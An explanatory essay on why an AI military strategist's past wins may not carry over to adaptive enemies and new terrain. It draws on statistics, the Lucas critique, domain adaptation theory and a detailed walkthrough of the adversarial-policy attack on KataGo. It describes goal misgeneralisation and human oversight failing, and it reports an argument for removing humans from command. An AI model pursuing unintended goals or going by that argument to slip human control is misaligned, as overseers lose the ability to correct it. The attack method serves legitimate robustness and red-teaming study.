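# Why an AI strategist's past wins may not carry over to adapting enemies and new conditions

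## What an AI strategist is, and what its record is asked to prove

An AI strategist is an AI system that recommends or makes operational and strategic choices in war, such as which forces to commit, where and in what order to strike, and when to stop. Armed forces already use AI to find targets and draft plans, and some military scholars expect machines to direct whole battles soon. Someone will first have to decide whether to trust a particular system, and the most readily available evidence will be its track record, meaning its past results in wargames, simulations or real operations.

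In a hypothetical case, an AI system has won every wargame its owners have run (a wargame is a staged conflict in which human or machine players make the decisions). It has since directed and won two short campaigns against enemies with old air defences in open desert. A third war now looks likely. The new enemy watched both campaigns and has had four years to think about them, and the fighting would take place among islands, with weapons that neither side has used in combat. Nobody disputes the system's wins, but none of them came against this enemy or in this place. The head of government must decide how far to rely on the system.

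*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) opens with a fictional scene. A military AI codenamed ARGUS has spent a week predicting cyber-attacks on the American power grid and guiding destroyers against drone swarms, with no visible mistake. Then it recommends lethal fire over the Baltics. Jamming has cut off the ground unit that could check. The officer in charge suspects that the enemy wants to bait NATO into shooting first, while a colleague reminds her that ARGUS was almost always right in training.

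The same article reports a real game at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team used the language model GPT-4o to help it plan and built on the model's first proposal. Half an hour into play, the team realised that the proposal ignored limits on resources, and one member still answered, "The machine said it was okay." This is a single anecdote, and current models are far stronger than GPT-4o. But the player's mistake was to defer to the model, and a stronger model with a better record would make that mistake more tempting.

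### The terms

A system's policy is the rule, learned or written, that determines what it does given what it observes. When enemy radars go silent, for example, one policy sends reconnaissance drones and another holds the aircraft back. Researchers often write a policy as π(a | o), the probability that the system takes action a when it observes o. A past war provides evidence about π for the observations that came up in it, but doesn't settle what the policy prescribes for others.

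The training distribution is the range of situations and opponents a system encountered in training, and how often it encountered each. Situations that were absent from training, or very rare in it, are out of distribution. Frequency matters as much as range, because a simulator may allow for the blockade of an island port but produce one so rarely that the system learns almost nothing about blockades.

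In self-play, a system learns by playing against copies of itself. The copies improve as the system does, so it always has opponents at about its own level. This works very well for chess because a program can hold the complete rules, and the simulated game is the real game. War has no complete set of rules to program. Wilcox and Metcalf object that self-play simulations still depend on the data their builders start from, and that a system can learn the wrong lessons from bad data. A long run of self-play victories therefore shows skill at simulated war, and someone still has to argue that the simulator resembles the next real war.

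### Military use in late 2026

The best-documented military system of this general kind is the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. NATO's version reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 (NATO, 2026), and the alliance's military headquarters announced this on 30 June (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). All the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations, use Maven for intelligence and operations data (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

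CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how users plan and order a strike with the software. Maven fuses feeds from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted signals onto one map, where computer-vision models draw boxes around possible targets. A user selects one, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it. The user compares them on time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. Language models in the system sift intelligence reports and can draft "courses of action", the military term for candidate plans, according to a Pentagon spokesperson quoted in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*.

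So Maven is an AI strategist only in the weakest sense. It makes recommendations, and most of them are tactical, such as which aircraft to use against which target. David Deptula, the retired general who was principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI controlling it. Based on the public evidence, Maven appears to support it. A source familiar with the military's use of Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven during the Iran war, said in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* that people still drove the targeting process. It is less clear how closely they checked the system's output, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* treats the degree of human oversight in Iran as unknown.

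Militaries are working to use AI more widely in planning and command. According to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), one Pentagon project, Agent Network, aims to put AI agents inside command systems such as Maven, and another, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and testing. In South Korea, Park, Shim and Kim's *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) sets out a design that would automate the whole planning phase: analysing the mission, developing courses of action, testing them by wargame and simulation, and choosing one. The paper also notes that secrecy leaves very few public evaluations of such end-to-end systems, so the invented head of government would have a kind of record that outsiders have rarely been able to examine.

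### What the figures from Iran measure

Officials already offer one large operational record as proof. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, presented it to a House subcommittee in May. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. He wrote that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds" and concluded that "the question now is not whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users.

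Maven plainly helps fewer people handle more targets. Stanley gave the period as 38 days at a conference that month, so the 13,000 targets come to about 340 a day. CSIS reports more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. It also cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 soldiers matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. The speed figures are less precise. Besides "days into seconds", Stanley testified that the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours, but he defined neither measure.

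These all measure activity. They show that a staff can find and hit targets faster, which has real military value. They don't show whether the strikes brought Iran's government any closer to what Washington wanted, which is the question a strategist has to answer. RUSI's researchers similarly warn against substituting operational efficiency and tactical impact for strategy.

M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory in Canberra, defines strategy in *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) as the purposeful calculation of how means relate to ends, in pursuit of political objectives, "under conditions of interaction and uncertainty". This definition does not reserve strategy for human beings. Smith leaves open whether a machine could exercise the judgement strategy requires, but insists that judgement differs from a capacity to gather and reason from information.

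Each part of that definition covers something a strike count omits. One part is means, which include munitions. According to Defense One's report on a later speech by Stanley, the Iran war showed that the Pentagon could not easily match its planned operations to the munitions it would have over the next 90 days. A force can strike a record number of targets while using up the weapons it needs for the following month, and the extra strikes will make its count look better.

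Ends are harder to measure. On the first day of the war, a US missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a preliminary military assessment that American intelligence maps had never shown that the building had been converted from military to civilian use. Officials blamed human error, and it is unclear whether AI played any part. A tally of targets struck gives such a strike the same weight as a successful one, regardless of the political damage.

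Interaction means that the enemy also makes choices, partly in response to one's own. Stanley told the same conference, according to Breaking Defense, "My biggest fear is really not the adversary at this point." He was worried about running short of computing power. Yet his testimony describes Iranian drones and missiles aimed at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. He took this as a sign that adversaries see the infrastructure behind AI as the place to compete. If he is right, the enemy had begun to adapt before the record was complete.

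On Smith's definition, a win results from particular means, a particular political end and a particular opponent's replies. The head of government wants to use the record as proof that the system can do the calculation again when some of these have changed, which is a much stronger claim than that it did the calculation well before.

### Lacey's case for machine command

An AI strategist's record matters more if people cannot stay in charge and catch its mistakes. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, thinks they cannot. In Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), he predicts that beyond 2030 AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the decisive early engagements. He writes that any military "will lose" if it "insists on keeping humans in the loop", where they approve each action, or even on the loop, where they set goals and limits, watch,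 and step in when necessary.

His argument rests on speed. Networked systems will take in sensor data, decide and act in microseconds. Thousands of swarms, each of thousands of drones, will attack at once across air, sea and land, alongside cyber-attacks and fighting in space, and software agents will reassign the surviving drones as others are lost. No human staff could follow such a battle. A side that pauses so that a person can intervene gives its opponent time to destroy it, so it will lose to a similar force that doesn't pause.

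Lacey's argument assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do, although he expects a version specialised for war to arrive in any case. Humans must still make the decision to start a war. They must also write the "commander's intent" beforehand, a statement of aims and limits that he imagines running to tens of thousands of pages. This is the last order a human gives the machine.

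Hill and Gerras, of the US Army War College, use psychology to reach a similar conclusion. They argue that people who face more machine recommendations than they can review will start to approve them in batches, defer to them, or quietly change the system's settings. They quote an Israeli officer who used the Lavender targeting system. He said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing but a stamp of approval. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval may not amount to control.

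The tempo argument is right that delay does more harm as the opponent gets faster, but it assumes that both sides choose about equally well. A system that makes bad choices gains nothing from making them in microseconds. Lacey's evidence that the choices will be good is mostly extrapolation from the strikes on Iran and the pace of AI progress. He cites a fivefold gain in targeting speed from Maven and a further tenfold gain from Claude, while CSIS attributes the tenfold gain to computer vision and the fivefold gain to language models. Neither figure measures the quality of the choices. Lacey also acknowledges that the loser of the opening battle may refuse to accept defeat, in which case soldiers would continue the war on the ground.

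If Lacey is right about tempo, nobody will be able to correct the system during the fighting. People will then have to decide whether to trust it before the war, when past results are most of the evidence they have, so its track record matters even more.

### Two changes and two failures

Lacey concedes that such systems may be brittle and collapse when they meet something outside their training data. He wants officers to learn how to stop machines from misreading the commander's intent, and he expects the enemy's system to be rewriting itself throughout the battle. These worries mix the question of what has changed since the record was made with the separate question of how the system fails as a result.

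The change may be in the enemy or in the conditions. An adaptive adversary studies a system's behaviour and changes its own play to counter it; exploitability measures, roughly, how much such an opponent can gain. Conditions such as terrain, weapons, alliances or the kind of war may change without anyone intending to cause the system trouble. In either case, the system may lose competence, so that it still pursues the right goal but cannot achieve it. Or it may stay competent but pursue a wrong goal that happened to coincide with the intended one in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Combining the two kinds of change with the two kinds of failure gives four cases.

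| | The system loses competence | The system keeps its competence and pursues the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| **The enemy adapts** | Exploited: the enemy finds situations that the policy handles badly, and brings them about. | Baited: the enemy works out which results the system pursues, and offers them cheaply. |
| **The conditions are new** | Degraded: the theatre or the weapons differ from those in training, and skill falls away. | Astray: the system performs skilfully in the new conditions, towards an end its owners did not intend. |

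## What a run of past wins allows one to infer

Suppose the head of government's system has won all 50 of its wargames. To forecast from that record, statisticians ask how bad the system could be and still plausibly have won them all.

Let p be the chance of losing any one contest. If p stays the same and the contests are independent, the chance of winning n in a row is (1 − p)^n. A system that loses 10% of the time would win 50 straight only about once in 200 attempts, so 10% is hard to believe. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have a chance of exactly 5%:

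p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a system has won all n of its contests, the 95% upper bound on its loss rate is about 3/n, so 50 straight wins give a bound of about 6%. The approximation is accurate enough for more than about 30 cases. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations without any deaths or complications. The bound means that a system with a loss rate above 6% would win 50 straight less than 5% of the time, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 6%.

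The two real campaigns alone give a bound of 78%, which rules out very little. Nearly all the statistical evidence comes from the wargames.

The calculation assumes that the next contest comes from the same process as the past ones, with the same software and the same mix of opponents, terrain and weapons. If engineers retrained the system after its fortieth win, most of the record belongs to an older policy. More wins under the old conditions tighten the bound on the probability of losing another contest under those conditions, but they don't help much in predicting how the system will do against a new enemy in a new theatre.

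### Counting opponents instead of games

A record of 1,000 straight wins lowers the bound to 0.3%. But suppose the system played only five opponents, 200 times each. Whether 1,000 is the right value of n then depends on why the system might lose. If it loses through bad luck, such as a stray missile hitting a headquarters, every game is a fresh chance to lose and all 1,000 count. If it loses to particular ways of playing, 200 games against an opponent who never tries them provide little more evidence than one game.

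For a first game against a new opponent, the cautious choice is to count each past opponent, rather than each game, as one trial. With five trials, the upper bound on the chance of losing is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. The 0.3% bound applies to another game against one of the same five opponents, and the 45% bound applies to a game against someone outside that group. Because real contests involve luck as well as style, the useful number of trials usually lies between five and 1,000, and finding it requires evidence beyond the win count.

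Self-play makes this worse, since a system can play millions of games without meeting an opponent that plays differently. One Go program had a near-perfect record against strong players and still had a weakness that an opponent trained to find it could exploit repeatedly. The invented system's two campaigns have a milder version of the problem, since they were so alike that they may be closer to one trial than two.

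### How the past opponents came to be there

Even the 45% assumes that the five opponents are a random sample of those the system might meet. In war, somebody chooses whether to fight, usually after considering who is likely to win. Fearon (2002) explains in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that historical cases exist because people made choices, and that whatever influenced those choices may also have influenced the outcomes.

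Fearon's example is the threat that a state issues to stop an aggressor during a crisis. He argues that in a collection of crises, the more credible threats will fail more often, even if credibility prevents many crises from starting. A challenger considers the defender's likely resolve before starting a crisis, so one that then faces a highly credible threat tends to be a state that wants change badly enough to risk war.

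A feared AI strategist would have a similar effect. As its wins accumulate, governments that expect to lose will make concessions or stay out of its way. Of those still willing to fight, some will have badly misjudged the odds and others will have found a way to counter the system. Its owner can't tell from its past wins which kind of opponent it is facing.

States often misjudge their chances in war. Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, count 79 large interstate wars between 1815 and 1991 and find that the state that started the war won 55% of them. For the 23 wars since 1945, the figure is 33%. They take this as a sign of miscalculation, although they accept that a few states, such as Egypt in 1973, may have had reasons to start a war they expected to lose. So an enemy's willingness to fight is weak evidence that it has found a way to beat the system. The figures also suggest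 that some of the system's past opponents may have misjudged their chances, which would make its wins against them less impressive.

An AI strategist's record also depends on which wars its owner chooses to fight. In an exchange introduced by Christopher Ball, scholars debate whether democracies win most of their wars mainly because they choose them more carefully than autocracies do (Ball, Reiter and colleagues, 2011). Dan Reiter thinks so, and *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* sets out the reasoning: leaders who would lose office after a defeat are cautious, and open debate exposes bad plans, so democracies tend to pick weak or vulnerable opponents. Michael Desch and Alexander Downes reply that the history doesn't support this, and the two sides argue over cases including the Six Day War and the American escalation in Vietnam. Whichever side is right, a government could give a mediocre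 AI strategist a perfect record by using it only in easy wars.

Tests involve selection as well. If a red team (a group that plays the enemy and looks for weaknesses) finds nothing in three weeks of searching, its employer learns that any weakness probably takes that team longer to find, but the enemy in the invented case has had four years.

Wargame designers decide which scenarios come up and how often. Suppose blockades make up 2% of a designer's scenarios and the system would lose every one. It would still have a 36% chance (0.98^50) of playing 50 games without meeting a blockade.

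### What changes when people rely on the record

Selection concerns how a record came about. A further difficulty arises when people act on it, because others respond to what they do.

The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about government policy. When he wrote, economists were using statistical models to advise governments, and the models forecast well. They also implied that a government could permanently raise output and employment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), explained why the relationship in the data could be real and still fail once a government tried to use it. In a simplified form of his model, firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected:

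output = trend + k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

While average inflation is steady, expected inflation is constant, and economists see a stable link between inflation and output. If the government then permanently raises inflation, people come to expect the higher rate, the gap between actual and expected inflation averages zero again, and output returns to its trend. Without a theory of expectations, economists could not have predicted this from the earlier data. Lucas concluded that such models were invalid for comparing policies, however well they had forecast.

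In war, the enemy's behaviour takes the place of the public's expectations. The system's record shows how enemies responded to the way its owner used to fight. If the owner now gives the system more authority, enemies have a reason to fight differently. Nobody has robbed Fort Knox, but that does not show that its guards are unnecessary. Similarly, if human officers vetted the system's plans during its two campaigns, its clean record is poor evidence that the officers are unnecessary, though a government might want to use it to justify removing them.

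Lucas accepted that short-term forecasts can stay accurate for a while, because people usually adapt slowly. Econometricians have also disputed how often the effect he described makes models fail in practice. Lucas held that people's responses become easier to predict when a government announces its rule and they understand it. A military can't announce its system's policy, because that would help the enemy work out a best response. But if Lucas is right, keeping the policy secret also makes the enemy's response harder to forecast.

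*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes a related idea for machine learning. Standard theory assumes that a model faces a fixed distribution of cases. The paper replaces that fixed distribution with D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on the model θ. For example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The framework covers deliberate adaptation as a special case, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the label to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to change the model's output.

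Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split a model's average loss after deployment into two parts:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Here φ is whatever was in use when the data were collected. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the new model's loss if the world carried on as before, and a track record can estimate it. The term in square brackets is the change in loss caused by deployment. This change may be favourable, for example if enemies surrender sooner to a system they fear, but a record made before anyone relied on the system contains no direct evidence of that change.

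Forecasting is still possible despite these problems. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that at least one public forecast can come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. This contradicts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that a published economic forecast would always defeat itself.

An enemy's response need not vary continuously with a model's prediction. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues that fits war well, a model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 whenever the number is above one half and 1 whenever it is below. The number could be the predicted chance of an attack in the north, by an enemy who sees the prediction and goes where the defender doesn't expect him. If engineers keep retraining the model on the latest attack, its predictions will alternate between 1 and 0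 forever and be wrong each time. The model does best by always answering one half, which favors neither outcome.

Retraining provably settles down when the distribution shifts only mildly as the model changes and the loss function is smooth and strongly curved. The theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution. An enemy who spends four years learning about an unchanged system violates that assumption, even if he never changes his behavior suddenly.

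### From old conditions to new ones

New terrain can hurt a system without anybody responding to it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how much worse a rule can do when conditions change. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

A rule's error is the share of cases it gets wrong. Its error in new conditions is at most the sum of three terms: its error in the old conditions, a distance between the old and new conditions, and the combined error, old plus new, of the best single rule for both. The distance depends on how often two rules of the same general type disagree with each other. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of such rules, between their rate of disagreement in the old conditions and in the new. If the past error is 2%, the distance 10% and the combined error 5%,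 the rule will get at most 17% of the new cases wrong.

Analysts can estimate the distance between old and new observations without knowing any right answers. Roughly, they train a second program to tell them apart, and the more easily it succeeds, the greater the distance. A military staff could do this before a war with sensor data from the desert and the islands.

λ is much harder to know, because it depends on the right answers in the new conditions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show how badly one can go wrong without them. They place cases along a line at evenly spaced points. The old cases occupy the odd-numbered points and the correct answer is always "no". The new cases occupy the even-numbered points and the correct answer is always "yes". A rule may only choose a cut-off, answering "yes" below it and "no" above. As the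 points get closer together, the measured distance shrinks towards zero. Yet the rule that was perfect on the old cases gets almost every new one wrong.

Similarly, a radar that stopped transmitting in the desert campaigns had perhaps been destroyed, but among the islands, a radar crew may go silent to wait for aircraft to come closer. The right responses would be opposite, even though the sensor data would look alike.

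The bound supports some trust in a record if the new observations resemble the old ones and there are independent reasons to think that one way of fighting works in both places. When the right-hand side is large, the bound gives no assurance, but it doesn't predict failure either, because it is only an upper limit. The bound also covers yes-or-no judgements about independent cases, whereas an AI strategist makes a sequence of decisions that alter the situations it meets later. An adaptive adversary can also choose T after studying h, so a distance measured before the war may no longer apply.

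### The case for trusting a winning record

These bounds are arguably pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that 3/n is a cautious limit, and that decision-makers who use it to compare options may end up mixing methods. A government would make this mistake if it compared the system's worst plausible loss rate with its best estimate of a human general's loss rate. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from few trials, estimates the chance of losing as (losses + 1)/(trials + 2). This is about 2% after 50 wins, 14% after beating five opponents and 25% after winning two campaigns. These estimates are much lower than the bounds, but they rest on the same assumption that the next contest resembles the past ones.

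Other knowledge should count too. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use everything they know when an event hasn't yet happened, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". If engineers understand why the system wins, or have watched it cope with surprises, they can reasonably expect it to do better than the count of wins alone suggests. By the same principle, they should also take into account the enemy's four years of study.

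A long winning run is also unlikely to be luck. A system with an even chance in each contest would win ten in a row about once in 1,024 attempts. If the ten opponents were varied and tried hard to win, general skill is a far better explanation than ten separate coincidences. General skill is also more likely to carry over to an eleventh opponent than a trick that worked on one.

Governments appoint human generals who have fought in one war or none, so it would be unfair to require 50 wars of an AI strategist. There were 79 large interstate wars in 176 years, too few for any general to build a statistically reliable record. Leaders rely instead on exercises, on how an officer explains a plan, and on long familiarity with how people behave when surprised.

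The defender is right about skill, though skill may not survive a particular enemy's preparation.

### A record that would support more

The owners of an AI strategist can copy it and test the copies against as many opponents as they can find, which no one can do with a general. The system would have to beat 29 independently chosen opponents without a loss to bring the 95% upper confidence bound on its chance of losing to a new opponent below 10%, or 59 to bring it below 5%. Opponents trained by the same team with the same methods shouldn't count separately.

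What the opponents are allowed to do matters even more. They should have a copy of the system to practise against, as much time as a real enemy could take, and a reward for winning. Someone other than the system's owner should choose the opponents, and should set the scenarios and the definition of a win beforehand, so that nobody can leave out an unfavourable game unnoticed. Repeated games against one opponent are then useful, provided the opponent can study its defeats and change its play between games. The owners can see whether the system's margin of victory shrinks from one rematch to the next, which a count of wins alone would not show.

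Engineers should test the same version that will be used in war, under conditions they kept out of its training. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue that expected performance is a weak guide when stakes are high, since rare conditions can cause most of the harm. They cite a recall of Waymo's driverless cars over a software fault that could let them pass stopped school buses, a situation that makes up a tiny part of all driving. They propose stress tests in which an adversary searches a stated range of departures from normal conditions for the one that does the most damage, but they report no results from war. Such a test would still depend on the range being wide enough to include what the enemy eventually does.

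## How an opponent that studies the system can beat it

An enemy who has studied an AI strategist for four years needs only one plan that beats that system, even if he hasn't become better at war in general. Game theorists call the strategy that does best against a fixed policy the best response to that policy. A policy can have an excellent record and still lose badly to a very simple best response, as rock-paper-scissors shows.

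### One policy with two records

Suppose a policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie nothing. Against someone who always plays scissors, the policy wins with rock half the time and loses with paper a quarter of the time, so it earns 0.25 a round. Against someone who always plays paper, it loses half the time and wins a quarter, so it earns −0.25. Against rock it breaks even. Over a long record against such players:

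average score = 0.25 × (share of scissors players − share of paper players)

The same policy would finish about 250 points ahead after a thousand rounds against scissors players, and about 250 points behind after a thousand against paper players.

Always playing paper is the best response here. Exploitability measures how much a best response gains, beyond what the opponent could secure if both sides played perfectly. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), a study of card-playing agents, defines it for a policy σ as:

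exploitability(σ) = max u(σ, τ) − v

Here u(σ, τ) is the opponent's average winnings when he plays strategy τ against σ, the maximum is over all of his strategies, and v is his average winnings when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors v is zero, so this policy's exploitability is 0.25.

A rock-paper-scissors policy that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, but on average it wins nothing, even against people who always play scissors. An AI strategist that learns to win by as much as possible against its past enemies will tend to acquire habits like playing extra rock. These habits improve its record, but the next enemy can exploit them and may not need long to notice them. In 100 rounds, an even-handed player would show rock about 33 times, give or take five, so 50 rocks would stand out to anyone keeping count.

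Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in small games such as heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with about 10^14 decision points, but not in Go, which has about 10^170. For games of that size, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, freeze the policy they want to test and train an opponent to beat it. Because the policy no longer changes, the opponent faces an ordinary learning problem, like learning to win a video game. Its winnings are a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, since a better-trained opponent might win more.

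### The attack on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

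KataGo learned mainly by self-play, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on one V100, a data-centre chip. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. It also looks ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" is roughly how many positions it examines. Without looking ahead, it plays like one of the hundred best players in Europe. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than any human.

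During a game, the researchers' attacking program, the adversary, could only place a stone or pass, like any other player. Beforehand, it could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it couldn't read the network's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. KataGo did not change throughout.

The adversary trained by playing against KataGo, because more self-play would only have produced another strong Go player. It learned only from its own turns, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Its network started from random values, partly because the researchers had ruled out copying KataGo's weights and partly to encourage it to try strange moves.

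When a self-play program looks ahead, it chooses its opponent's moves the way it would choose its own. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict what KataGo would play at each of KataGo's turns, so it could plan around KataGo's real replies, including mistakes.

The adversary began by playing an early version of KataGo, which was available because the developers had published the program's whole training history. A beginner playing random moves would have lost every game to a superhuman version and had little to learn from. Each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version. Once it could beat the latest version, the researchers gradually let KataGo search further ahead, up to 131,072 visits per move.

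The first adversary they trained found a trick with passing. It led KataGo to pass while behind on points, then passed as well, which ended the game. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without look-ahead and cost 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. The researchers blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass early, and the adversary then lost every game. When they repeated the whole procedure against the patched program, a second adversary found a deeper weakness, which the unpatched KataGo turned out to share:

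| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move. The last figure comes from 50 games, so it could be off by about 13 points in either direction. At that setting, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer, and it still lost most of the time. Training the second adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, or a little over three weeks on a hundred V100 chips.

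### The trap

The second adversary first places a small clump of stones in an area that KataGo will dominate. By normal standards the clump is dead, meaning it can't escape eventual capture. KataGo surrounds it, joining its own stones into a ring. The adversary then spends a hundred moves or more placing stones around the outside, often while KataGo plays elsewhere. The ring now has enemy stones on both sides and is running out of empty points. KataGo could still save it with a simple move but doesn't, and the adversary captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

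In one game that a Go expert on the team analyzed in detail, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary started the clump at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won easily with moves that someone with a few months' experience might have found. In a typical loss, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

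Supervising an AI strategist by watching its confidence could therefore fail. An officer relying on KataGo's own estimate would have had no reason to intervene until it was too late.

### A poor player with one good trick

The adversary is bad at Go. The researchers let the public play it online for a month, and over more than 2,300 games it ranked at about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. Tony Wang, himself a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points in the two games listed on the team's web page *Human games*. Yet the adversary beats KataGo, which beats every beginner. Similarly, an enemy army that most of its neighbours could defeat might still beat a particular AI strategist, so its poor reputation would not be a good reason to expect the AI to win.

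People can also use the trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played the strongest program on a popular Go server. He won 14 of 15 games, and in the other he captured the ring but lost on points. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough for a top professional to beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each, and other people have since used the trick against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

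The adversary by itself did much less well against other programs, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Its look-ahead still modeled the opponent as KataGo, so it kept mispredicting the other programs' replies. Pelrine could adjust because he understood the idea behind the moves.

Finding KataGo's weakness required a copy of the system and thousands of chip-days of computing, but one person could then exploit it after reading the game records. If an AI strategist has a similar weakness, the enemy's research institute could find it and brief its commanders. They might even use the finding against a system the institute never had a copy of, provided that system learned in a similar way.

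### Why self-play left the hole

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that networks like KataGo's have difficulty judging ring-shaped groups, which are normally very rare. Self-play would tend to keep them rare. Giving up a clump of stones and then crawling around the outside of a ring is a losing plan against an opponent that replies sensibly, so training a program to win discourages it. And if one copy of the program misjudges rings, the other does too, so it won't deliberately exploit the mistake.

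Wang and colleagues note that an idealised form of self-play converges on a policy that nobody can exploit. KataGo's training was enormous by ordinary standards but fell far short of that ideal. It removed the weaknesses that copies of KataGo tend to run into and left others that an opponent was unlikely to reach by accident but could quite easily reach on purpose.

Looking further ahead helps only up to a point, because the same network guides the search. The team's expert picked ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had made the move that lost the game. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary that had trained against deeper search set slower traps, with the capture coming an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 for an earlier adversary. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions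 from games it had lost at a million, it chose a losing move every time. More search would probably make an AI strategist harder to trap without making it safe from an enemy who had practised against a system that searches for longer.

Many people would have expected a superhuman program to be safe from such an opponent. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) accepts that results in games such as Go are often not transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. It proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. But it argues that these cycles mostly involve weak strategies. If all strategies are stacked by skill, the stack is shaped like a spinning top, wide in the middle, where style matters a great deal, and narrow at the tip,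 where results depend almost entirely on skill. A program that beats every professional ought to be near the tip.

Wang and colleagues present KataGo's defeats as evidence against this view, but the formal version of the theory may be consistent with them. It sorts strategies into layers, where everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one. A cycle can't cross layers, because a lower strategy would then have to beat a higher one. KataGo, the adversary and the beginner form a cycle, so they would all belong to the same layer, and KataGo would be much further from perfect play than its results suggested. Czarnecki and colleagues had themselves warned that training can produce highly exploitable strategies, and they mention exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

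On this reading, strong play may become transitive very close to perfection, but beating every opponent so far doesn't show that a system is that close. A government that trusted its AI strategist because nobody had beaten it would be inferring near-perfect play from an unbeaten record.

Like KataGo, DeepMind's self-play program AlphaZero can be exploited. Timbers and colleagues trained opponents against two versions of it that differed in how they learned to evaluate Go positions. The stronger version won about 77% of its games against the weaker one. But an opponent trained to exploit the stronger version won roughly 40% of the time, while one trained against the weaker version won only about 20%. A military that chose between two systems by having them compete could likewise end up with the more vulnerable one.

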